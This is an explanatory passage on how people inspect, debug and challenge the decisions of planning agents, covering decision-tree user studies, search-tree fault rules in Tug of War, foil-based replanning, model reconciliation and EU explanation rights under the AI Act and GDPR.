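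Some comments help explain the program's low ratings. One participant said the program made them "second guess" their initial choice, and another called it "functionally useless" for the task. A participant who had the tree said it helped them focus on the other car that mattered most to the decision.

### Does the result reverse for people with little computing experience?

According to the preprint, people with little computing experience scored 2.16 points higher on prediction with the modified text than with the tree. The 2024 article gives the same number but says that their *relative* scores improved with the text, which might just mean that the tree's lead was smaller for them.

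The second reading fits the other figures better. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience. If the other 185 had scored 2.16 points lower with the tree, the 46 would have needed to score about 21 points higher with it to produce an overall lead of 2.52, but the largest possible difference is 16 points.

The 2.16 could instead be the amount by which the tree's lead shrinks for inexperienced people. If 2.52 is the lead among experienced people, the lead among inexperienced people is 0.36. If 2.52 is the average lead for everyone, the lead among inexperienced people is about 2.1. Either way, the tree still helps inexperienced people, but less than it helps experienced people. Separate averages for the two groups would show which reading is right.

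Participants also rated their own computing experience, and Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest replacing these ratings with a short quiz. Under either interpretation, designers should test a tree on people with the same background as its intended users.

### Spotting bad advice

People can predict an agent's choice without knowing whether it is good. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanations help people decide when to accept advice. They gave 286 participants 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary people, such as what someone would probably prefer. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each, and five of its suggestions were wrong.

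One group got no explanations, and seven groups each got a different kind. The decision-tree group saw a flow chart whose three true-or-false checks led to the suggested answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer.

The eight groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or in how many right or wrong suggestions they accepted. On a questionnaire about how explainable the assistant was, the tree averaged 164 points, compared with 158 for no explanation and 177 for explanations that described how a story would have to change for another answer to be right. People who gave higher ratings answered slightly more accurately, but the correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation.

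This doesn't contradict the driving study, because the tasks differ. A reader can follow a flow chart correctly without knowing whether its checks make sense. The study also has limited relevance to planning agents, because the researchers wrote the suggestions and explanations by hand, so there was no agent whose decision process the trees could match.

### Following a tree of unnamed features

*ReShap* presents a method that fits surrogate trees to all the states an agent visits over 1,000 games. In the paper's human study, fifty people received a decision tree for Ms Pac-Man and the values of its features in four situations, and had to work out which action the tree would give. The researchers recorded their answers, the time they took and their trust ratings from 1 to 5.

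An answer counted as right if it matched the tree's action, even if the agent would have acted differently. Participants could therefore have scored full marks on a tree that always mispredicted the agent. The features also had no clear meaning, as in Qian and Zhao's trees, so people could follow every test in the tree without learning anything about the game.

It isn't clear which tree the participants saw. The four questions use features 2, 4 and 12, with values such as 15,111.683. But the path the paper traces through what should be the same tree tests features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds of 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08. Qian and Zhao's earlier tree began by comparing feature 12 with 14,173.283, so the participants may have read a tree from that work.

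The results appear only in charts, and no comparison group used another format or worked without a tree. These results can't support the paper's conclusion that its method preserves human comprehension and trust.

Another problem is that the researchers cut the paper's printed trees to three levels for readability but calculated agreement and return with the full trees. Readers therefore see simpler trees than the ones the researchers scored.

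The paper's trees for a moon-landing task would make a better test because their features are physical quantities, such as vertical speed and rotation. In one example, the lander is descending at a speed of 0.58. The tree checks vertical speed, then rotation, then vertical speed again, which leads to the decision to fire the main engine. A reader can judge whether that decision is sensible, but the human study didn't include this task.

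The most readable tree in the paper is a single leaf that always predicts action 8. It explains one of the Ms Pac-Man agents, which chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states. Anyone can see from this tree that the agent ignores what happens in the game. Most faults are less obvious, and some don't show in the agent's actions at all.

### Four hours with search trees

Lam and colleagues looked for faults of this less obvious kind in their agent for Tug of War, the two-lane strategy game. Three of the system's main software developers and two of the agent's designers worked together for about four hours. They assumed that the minimax search was sound, so they looked for mistakes in what the agent had learned, such as its prediction of the next state, rather than trying to understand each decision as a whole.

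This made the task manageable, because a person can often check one prediction without being good at the game. The group found the base that regained health, which the rules forbid, in the tree for decision 39, near the end of a game. They suspected the agent had too little training with badly damaged bases, because it usually won and so rarely saw them.

Another flaw involved the two lanes, which are independent of each other. Each player can buy buildings in only one lane per turn. In two branches of one tree, both players bought in the top lane, so the predictions for the bottom lane should have been identical, but the agent predicted different numbers of marines there.

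A third flaw affected the decision more directly. The agent predicted that one of its bases would have about zero health at decision 26, which should have ended the game. The tree continued to an impossible decision 27, and the value function gave the agent some chance of winning from there. Minimax passed this value up the tree, so a losing line of play ranked above an arguably better one. Lam and colleagues note that the fault could also lie in the search itself, since the code that builds the tree should have stopped at zero health.

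After finding the health error by eye, the group wrote a script to look for it in every tree from six lost games. In four of those games, shortly before losing, the agent predicted that a base would regain health, sometimes by more than 10%.

The case study is good evidence that search trees can reveal faults that a replay of the game would not show. It is weaker evidence that other people would find those faults, because the five participants worked as one group, had built the system, and knew which parts were learned. No second group worked from the replays alone, so we don't know how many of the faults could be found only with the trees.

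### Choosing which decisions to inspect

A game can have up to 40 decisions, each with its own tree of 3,000 leaves, so the group had to choose where to look. It started with 13 games the agent had lost, assuming that bad reasoning had contributed to the losses. Early decisions turned out uninformative. The agent gave nearly every action the same chance of winning, since a strong player can recover from an early mistake.

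The group then concentrated on two kinds of decision: those just before a sudden drop in the estimated chance of winning, and those where the estimates varied visibly between actions. Lam and colleagues also mention a measure from other researchers, called criticality, that could automate part of this:

criticality(*s*) = highest *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average *Q*(*s*, *a*).

In the invented strategy game, the three actions are worth 0.40, 0.55 and 0.54. The average is about 0.50, so the criticality is 0.05. A high criticality means that acting at random would be much worse than taking the best action.

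All these methods depend on the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. In one example, the agent gave each of its top 22 actions a 100% chance of winning. That decision has zero criticality, and its estimates don't vary. But if the agent was overconfident, a person should have inspected it.

Choosing lost games is an efficient way to find faults, but it has a similar drawback. It can't show how common the faults are, because they may also occur in games that the agent wins. Lam and colleagues suggest that future tools could show how similar a part of a tree is to parts that inspectors have already checked, so that they would know how much they had covered.

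*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a newer tool, a video player that selects moments by marking the agent's decision points on its timeline. In one scenario, an agent controlled by a decision tree keeps chopping wood after its human partner has enough to build a house. The person finds the moment in the video and asks a language model which phase of the tree the agent was in.

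People can also search for situations themselves. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) asked participants to find an agent's faults in a highway simulation. It compared ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people query the agent's behaviour, with HIGHLIGHTS, which produces a fixed video summary. The Tug of War study had no such comparison group. However, both tools show what the agent did, not the futures it considered, so neither would reveal a base that regains health only in a prediction.

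### Turning a fault into a rule

Using software to check every tree removes much of the need to choose which ones to read. In *Beyond Value*, Lam and colleagues developed the idea behind their script into a general method. They adapted it from CHECKLIST, which tests language software on large sets of examples made from templates. In their version, a person writes a rule describing something that should never, or almost never, appear in the agent's reasoning, and software searches every stored tree for it.

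There are three classes of rule:

- A state rule examines one predicted situation, for example to find troops on the field that no building could have produced.
- A transition rule compares a state with the one predicted to follow it.
- A symmetry rule compares the agent's predictions for a state with its predictions for a mirrored version. Swapping the top and bottom lanes, for instance, should swap the chances of winning in each lane.

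The health error needs a transition rule. For the agent's own top base, it is

`inputState.friendlyHealthTop < outputState.friendlyHealthTop`

The input state comes before the predicted step, and the output state comes after it. The rule describes the violation, so every case that matches it is an error. The software translates the rule into a database query that links each state to the players' actions and the next predicted state, and keeps the cases where health goes up. In one case, health rises from 1,991 to 1,994.

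The person then sees a bar chart with the number of violations at each decision. Clicking on a bar opens the relevant part of that decision's search tree, with the violations highlighted. To check symmetry rules, the software also has to create the mirrored states, which never occurred in the game, and run the agent's learned components on them. Checking these rules is therefore a kind of intervention on the input.

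People can write rules only for states with readable features, such as health and number of troops. The method therefore can't test agents like MuZero, whose predicted states are lists of numbers with no fixed meanings.

### One game, thousands of violations

The developers tried the method on one lost game with 29 decisions and, by their count, 103,520 predicted transitions:

| What the rule looks for | Violations | Where they occurred |
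|---|---|---|
| The enemy's top base regains health | 26,540 | Almost every decision after the first two |
| The agent's top base regains health | 2,403 | Five decisions |
| The enemy's base is damaged although the agent has no buildings | 6,311 | The first five decisions |
| Immortals, an expensive type of unit, appear without a building to produce them | 663 | Three decisions, with 611 at the last one |
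| Banelings, a cheaper type of unit, appear without a building to produce them | 2 | The second decision |

The method also helped the developers suggest causes. The agent buys banelings more often than immortals, so it has probably had more practice at predicting where they come from. This fits the much smaller number of violations for banelings.

The 26,540 violations in the first row are about 26% of the 103,520 transitions, but that percentage is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. A total of 103,520 would average about 3,570 transitions for each of the 29 trees, yet the paper reports that no tree had more than 1,227. The total may count states or use a different definition of a transition.

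The 26,540 violations also come from a smaller number of separate faults, because one error in the learned model can recur in thousands of branches. Each violation counts equally, whether the rise is a few points or much larger. To decide what to fix first, developers also need to know how large each error is and how often it affects a decision.

Despite these errors, the agent won 80% to 90% of its games against other trained agents. The errors may have been mostly small, or they may have affected the competing actions about equally and cancelled out. Its opponents may also have been weak enough for the errors not to matter.

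### What seven students wrote

Lam and colleagues recruited seven graduate students to see whether other people could use the method. All had taken a course on reinforcement learning, but none knew the game or the software. After a 30-minute tutorial, they spent the rest of a two-hour session writing rules.

They wrote 126. The researchers judged 98 to be sound, meaning that they follow from the rules of the game and any violation is a real error. Another 12 described things that usually hold, so a violation is worth investigating. One of these was that if the agent has banelings and the enemy has bought no buildings for immortals, the enemy's base should lose health. The remaining 16 rested on mistaken assumptions about the game.

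About two thirds of the students' 110 usable rules were original rather than copied from the examples they had received, and some revealed faults that the researchers hadn't known about. For instance, the agent violated one student's rule that its chance of winning in the top lane should be zero if its top base has no health.

One student, however, wrote 41 of the 110 usable rules, many of them checks that a value stayed within its limits. The same student wrote a rule about one lane and then seven variants for other lanes and players. Software could generate such variants. Another student wrote only 13 usable rules but covered 10 of the 15 kinds of violation the researchers identified. The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly someone tested the agent.

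The results suggest that people with some training can learn to write valid rules quickly, but they don't show how much the tree display helped. Someone who knows that damage is permanent could write the health rule without seeing a tree, although the software still needs the stored trees to check it. A comparison group that wrote rules from a description of the game alone would show how much the display adds. The study had only seven students, all from one university, so the share of valid rules could be quite different among other users.

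### After-action review

Even with a good display, people may not know how to work through an agent's decisions. *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) describes AAR/AI, an adaptation of the after-action review, which some military organisations use to assess people's performance. For each decision, the reviewer records what happened, why it seems to have happened and what should change.

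In two later studies of the method, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues found that it helped participants organise their thoughts and consider the agent from many perspectives. Participants who had explanations based on the agent's model of the game could use them to show that its predictions were false. An explanation of a reactive agent has no such predictions to check.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) compared people who followed the review process with people who didn't, in a controlled study. Those who followed it had significantly higher precision (the share of reported faults that were real) and recall (the share of real faults that people found). Improving both matters because anyone can raise recall by reporting everything as a fault.

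This is stronger evidence than the Tug of War case study, but it supports the review process, not the tree. To measure the tree's value, a study would have to give everyone the same process but only some people the tree. Khanna and colleagues also suggest that labelling faults may have encouraged people to think beyond individual cases. A label such as "base regains health", once someone has applied it to several errors, is already close to a CHECKLIST rule.

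### Did the fault change the decision?

None of the Tug of War studies described here tested whether correcting a fault would have changed the agent's action. A search tree can contain many false predictions that had no effect on the agent's choice, so a fault found in the tree may not explain a loss.

In the invented strategy game, suppose the leaf value of 0.90 for "attack, top lane" depends on a mistaken prediction that a base regains health, and correcting the error lowers the value to 0.60. The agent still defends, because the opponent would still respond to an attack by choosing the bottom lane. The same kind of error in "defend, bottom lane" could change the decision, since a small drop in that value makes the agent save its money instead.

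Developers could run this test on the real agent. They would cap each base's predicted health at its previous level, rerun the planner's predictions and evaluations for the rest of the branch, and repeat the minimax calculation. Correcting one violation at a time could miss errors that matter only in combination, so they should also correct all of them at once. If the agent still chooses the same action, the health error doesn't explain that decision. The error may be worth fixing anyway, since it could change the choice in another game.

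## How can a person challenge an explanation and the decision behind it?

Developers who suspect that a prediction is wrong can correct it and rerun the planner. A bus dispatcher who disagrees with a decision can usually examine only the planner's explanation, and a passenger may not have access even to that. Both need to know whether they are disputing a false explanation, a wrong prediction or a bad objective, because each requires different evidence and a different fix.

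### Three kinds of challenge

Suppose a shared-ride planner sends vehicle 7 to pick up a passenger from a clinic, although vehicle 3 is nearer. The dispatcher asks why, and the software's explanation is that vehicle 3 had too many stops.

This answer may misreport the planner. Perhaps vehicle 3 had no other stops, and the planner rejected it because of a long predicted delay on a bridge. To show this, the dispatcher needs the record of the decision, including the values the planner computed and the rule it used to compare them. If she doubts the record too, someone has to change the number of stops and see whether the planner's choice changes. The remedy is to correct the explanation, though the decision may be good.

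The planner's prediction may be wrong instead. For example, it may still include roadworks on the bridge that ended yesterday. Evidence of the error has to come from outside the planner, such as from recent journey times or a call to a driver. The remedy is to correct the prediction and plan again. If the error recurs, developers have to repair the model that produces it. They could find the other decisions it affected by using rules like those that exposed the Tug of War agent's impossible health gains.

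Even if the explanation and the predictions are right, the planner may be pursuing the wrong objective or ignoring a constraint. If the passenger uses a wheelchair and vehicle 7 has no ramp, the relevant evidence is in the booking, the operator's rules or its contract with the clinic, rather than in traffic data. The remedy is to add the constraint or change the objective, then replan. A dispatcher may not have the authority to do this, since changing how the service weighs passengers' waits against each other affects every passenger.

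A false explanation also makes the other two challenges harder. If the software gives the stops as the reason when the planner's choice depended on the bridge, the dispatcher will argue about the stops. Even if she wins that argument, the planner could send vehicle 7 again. Someone who cares only about the decision therefore has a practical reason to want a faithful explanation.

### Planning with the person's alternative

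A person who can't say what is wrong with a plan can often say what they would have done instead. In a goal-plan tree, software uses this foil to select parts of an existing explanation. Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, make the planner plan with the foil, so that the person can compare the two results. Their method, XAI-Plan, repeats five steps:

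1. The person picks an action in the plan.
2. The software works out the state in which the agent would take that action and lists the other actions possible there.
3. The person chooses one of them.
4. The planner makes a new plan that includes it.
5. The software adds the new plan to a list, where the person can compare it with the others or change it further.

Step 4 can fail if the planner undoes the suggested action and returns to its original plan. The person learns nothing from this, so XAI-Plan can forbid it. The step can also fail if the planner follows the suggestion without achieving its purpose.

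In Borgo and colleagues' example, two drivers, two trucks and two packages start at a depot, and the packages have different destinations. The planner puts one package in each truck, and its plan finishes at time 62. The user wants to keep a truck in reserve, so she moves package 1 into truck 1 with package 2.

If the planner starts again from the beginning and treats the action she suggested as an extra goal, it swaps the packages, putting package 1 in truck 1, as she asked, and package 2 in truck 2. Both trucks still go out. If the planner instead continues from the state in which she made the suggestion, one truck delivers both packages and finishes at time 104. This answers her question by showing that using one truck takes 42 time units longer.

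Continuing from that state can also make a suggestion look worse than it is. In a second version of the problem, one driver's starting point is a long walk from the depot. The steps before the user's suggestion stay the same, so the truck waits for him even though the other driver is free, and the last delivery finishes at 186. Planning the parts before and after the suggestion separately removes the wait and brings the time back to 104. With the same durations, a plan that used both trucks would need the distant driver and take about 124. The user's suggestion is therefore faster than using both trucks, but the 186 result would have made it look slower.

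Borgo and colleagues acknowledge that separate planning can lose the context of a suggestion too. They also point out that comparing plans requires a measure, since one plan may be longer but cheaper. In the first version of the problem, the one-truck plan takes more time but uses fewer trucks. If the user's priorities between time and trucks differ from those in the planner's objective, she is challenging that objective.

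### A foil that loses because of one prediction

Suppose the shared-ride planner chooses the vehicle with the lowest cost, where

cost = minutes the new passenger waits + extra minutes for people already on board.

Vehicle 7 is nine minutes away and has one person on board, who would lose four minutes to the detour. Vehicle 3 is empty and five minutes away, but the planner predicts a 12-minute delay on the bridge. The dispatcher proposes vehicle 3, and the software shows her both plans:

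| Plan | Driving time | Predicted delay | Extra time for others | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 7 (the planner's choice) | 9 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Vehicle 3 (the foil) | 5 | 12 | 0 | 17 |
| Vehicle 3, with the delay corrected | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The foil is four minutes slower, entirely because of the delay at the bridge. The dispatcher knows that the roadworks ended yesterday, so she sets the delay to zero and reruns the planner, which now sends vehicle 3.

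Vehicle 3 wins whenever 5 + delay is less than 13, so she only needed evidence that the delay was under eight minutes, not its exact length. If software displayed this threshold, people would know what they need to show.

The dispatcher may also be wrong. Sending vehicle 3 takes 17 minutes instead of 13 if the roadworks are still there, which loses four minutes, but saves eight if she is right. If *p* is the probability that she is right, the expected time for vehicle 3 is 5*p* + 17(1 − *p*) minutes, which is below 13 if *p* is more than one third. So the planner could reasonably accept her correction even if it were fairly doubtful. In an emergency service, where accepting a wrong correction could do far more harm than accepting a right one would prevent, the operator should ask for stronger evidence.

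After a correction, the planner should reconsider every vehicle, not just the two in the dispute. It may have rejected another vehicle on the far side of the bridge because of the same false delay, and that vehicle may now be the best choice.

### When the planner never examined the foil

So far, the example assumes that the planner compared the two vehicles before it chose. Suppose instead that before the search began, a filter removed every vehicle whose driver finishes within the hour, including vehicle 3. When the dispatcher asks about vehicle 3, the software runs a new search, finds a cost of 17 and gives the bridge as the reason. The calculation is correct, but the bridge had nothing to do with the original decision.

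A search run after a person questions a decision shows what the planner would have found, but it doesn't explain why the planner made that decision. The same is true of the queen capture that the chess program's search left out.

Two reruns can tell these apart. The first forces the planner to use vehicle 3, which shows whether the foil is worse. The second corrects the bridge delay but leaves the planner free to choose. If it still sends vehicle 7, the predicted delay can't be the whole reason for its choice. Correcting the delay also won't help with the next booking as long as the filter keeps removing vehicle 3.

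Borgo and colleagues argue that a plan is justified if it is at least as good as the one the person would have chosen. They don't try to reconstruct the planner's reasoning, because they think people don't need the algorithm's steps put into words. This standard is sensible for a dispatcher who has to accept or reject a plan now, but poor for a passenger who suspects that the service avoids her neighbourhood. If a filter removed vehicles because of her postcode, a later search might still find an innocent reason, such as traffic, which would then be given as the explanation.

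A faithful display would mark which futures the planner examined before it decided and which the software added after someone asked for an explanation. To make the original decision repeatable, the operator also has to keep the inputs, the software version, any random numbers and a list of the options the planner discarded early.

### Correcting the person's picture of the task

Sometimes a person objects because they don't know something that is in the planner's model. Model reconciliation identifies what to tell them. Borgo and colleagues associate it with Subbarao Kambhampati's research group, which studies cases where a person and an agent have different models of the world.

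Let *M*ₚ be the person's model of the task and *M*ₐ the agent's. The software looks for the smallest set of changes, *E*, such that

the agent's plan is optimal in *M*ₚ + *E*.

Every change in *E* must bring the person's model closer to the agent's. Otherwise, the software could meet the definition with a convenient but made-up fact.

Suppose the roadworks are real this time and the dispatcher hasn't heard about them. In her model, vehicle 3 costs 5 and vehicle 7 costs 13, so the planner's choice of vehicle 7 looks foolish. She also doesn't know that vehicle 3 is due for a service next week or that vehicle 7 has a new driver. The software only needs to tell her about the roadworks, because they raise vehicle 3's cost to 17 and make vehicle 7 the best choice. It leaves out the other two facts because they don't change which vehicle is best.

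This procedure corrects only the person's model, not the agent's. If the roadworks ended yesterday and the planner's model is out of date, the software would give the dispatcher the same explanation as if they were still under way. The explanation would faithfully report what the planner's model contained, but a dispatcher who accepted it would stop objecting to a bad decision. The list of differences is still useful if the software presents it as things to check and lets her correct either model.

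Borgo and colleagues raise a different objection, that people can't understand an explanation in this form when the task is complex enough. A dispatcher may know every fact in the planner's model and still be unable to work out what follows from them. It is easier for her to compare two finished plans.

The method also assumes that the agent's plan is optimal in the agent's own model. Borgo and colleagues note that planners can't be expected to find optimal plans for many realistic tasks involving times and quantities. If the planner missed a better plan, its choice wouldn't be optimal even after the person was given the agent's complete model. The failure to find a suitable *E* would then be evidence against the decision.

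### Negotiating over goals in conversation

In the dispatch example, the planner and the dispatcher had the same goal. Often, though, only the person knows the priorities, and has to find out what they would need to give up to satisfy them. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, tested whether a language model makes this easier than ready-made questions do.

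They asked 131 people, recruited online, to plan a family's afternoon. The task had 19 goals, each worth points, and there wasn't enough time for all of them. Participants had 15 minutes to find a combination worth as many points as possible. The maximum was 27, and they earned a bonus for getting close. The software could tell them which combinations were possible, but it didn't have the point values.

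Its answers used conflicts and corrections. A conflict is a smallest set of goals that can't all be achieved together, and a correction is a smallest set of goals to give up so that the rest become possible. In the paper's small example, a parent wants to shop, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but can't do both of the last two. Those two goals form a conflict, and dropping either one is a correction. If the parent plans to go to the match and asks how to fit in cooking, the answer is to give up the match. The full task had 224 conflicts and 313 corrections.

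One group of 65 people chose questions from a fixed list and got template answers. The other 66 could type their own questions or click on suggested ones. For this group, the language model GPT-4.1-mini translated each question into a formal one and put the answer into words, while ordinary algorithms supplied the conflicts and corrections.

| Measure | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
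| People who reached 27 | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The scores were practically the same. The published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from about 1.2 points in favour of the templates to 1.8 points in favour of the language model. But people in the language-model group gave significantly higher ratings on two questions about whether the explanations helped them.

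They also asked half as many questions, but they didn't necessarily need less information. One typed question, such as whether any other goals would fit, could trigger a separate check for each goal. On average, their 11.4 questions led to 41.7 checks.

In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33). There was no such link in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that people benefit more from conversation when they use it more. That is possible, but participants chose how many questions to ask, so the keenest may have both asked more and tried harder.

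Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions and found that the model correctly identified both the type and the topic of 91. They didn't measure whether its worded answers matched the conflicts and corrections behind them, which is the most important measurement for a person who wants to challenge an explanation. The interface shows its interpretation of a question before answering, so people can catch a misreading themselves.

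The platform also fixed the starting situation and the possible actions, so participants could only insist on different goals. Someone who knew that the match would finish early could not enter that information. The study is evidence about negotiating over goals, but it does not show whether conversation helps people correct a planner's predictions.

### What EU law gives the person affected

A dispatcher can challenge a planner's decision because her employer gives her the tools to do so, but people affected by a decision depend more on the law. In the European Union, the main provisions are Article 86 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

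Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation bases the decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This account follows Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act.

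The Act lists the systems concerned, which include software that dispatches ambulances, police or firefighters, and software that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. Ordinary ride booking isn't on the list, so the passenger at the clinic probably couldn't use Article 86, but someone whose ambulance was sent elsewhere might be able to. Article 86 also excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic systems.

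The Act's amended dates don't make clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the Act in July 2026. For the listed systems, the rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* still gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. Article 86 isn't in the postponed sections, so on a plain reading it already applies. But those sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until they take effect.

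Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, concerns decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban on exclusively automated decisions, with exceptions such as contractual necessity and explicit consent. When a company relies on either of these exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. If a dispatcher genuinely reviews each assignment, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, but Article 86 can still cover a decision that a person makes with an AI system's help.

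The July 2026 regulation left Article 22 unchanged. The European Commission had proposed loosening the ban in a separate set of amendments. These were still before the Council and the European Parliament on 16 July, according to *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi also reports that a draft compromise among member states no longer contained the change to Article 22.

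Neither article expressly requires an explanation to be faithful. Article 86 arguably implies this, since a false account of the AI system's role doesn't explain that role. But it sets no test of accuracy and gives the person no right to see the search tree, propose an alternative decision for comparison or have the planner run again. A company could answer a request with a plausible paragraph that the recipient would have little means of checking. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the national authority that supervises compliance.

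Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to information about the logic of automated decisions, comes closer to requiring faithfulness. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted it as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A surrogate tree that matched an agent's decisions but not how it reached them would be hard to defend under that wording.

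Checking what a planner actually applied requires records from the time of the decision. The AI Act's requirements to build automatic logging into high-risk systems and to keep the logs have been postponed to December 2027. Until then, a person may have a right to an explanation of a decision even though the Act didn't require anyone to keep the search tree behind it.
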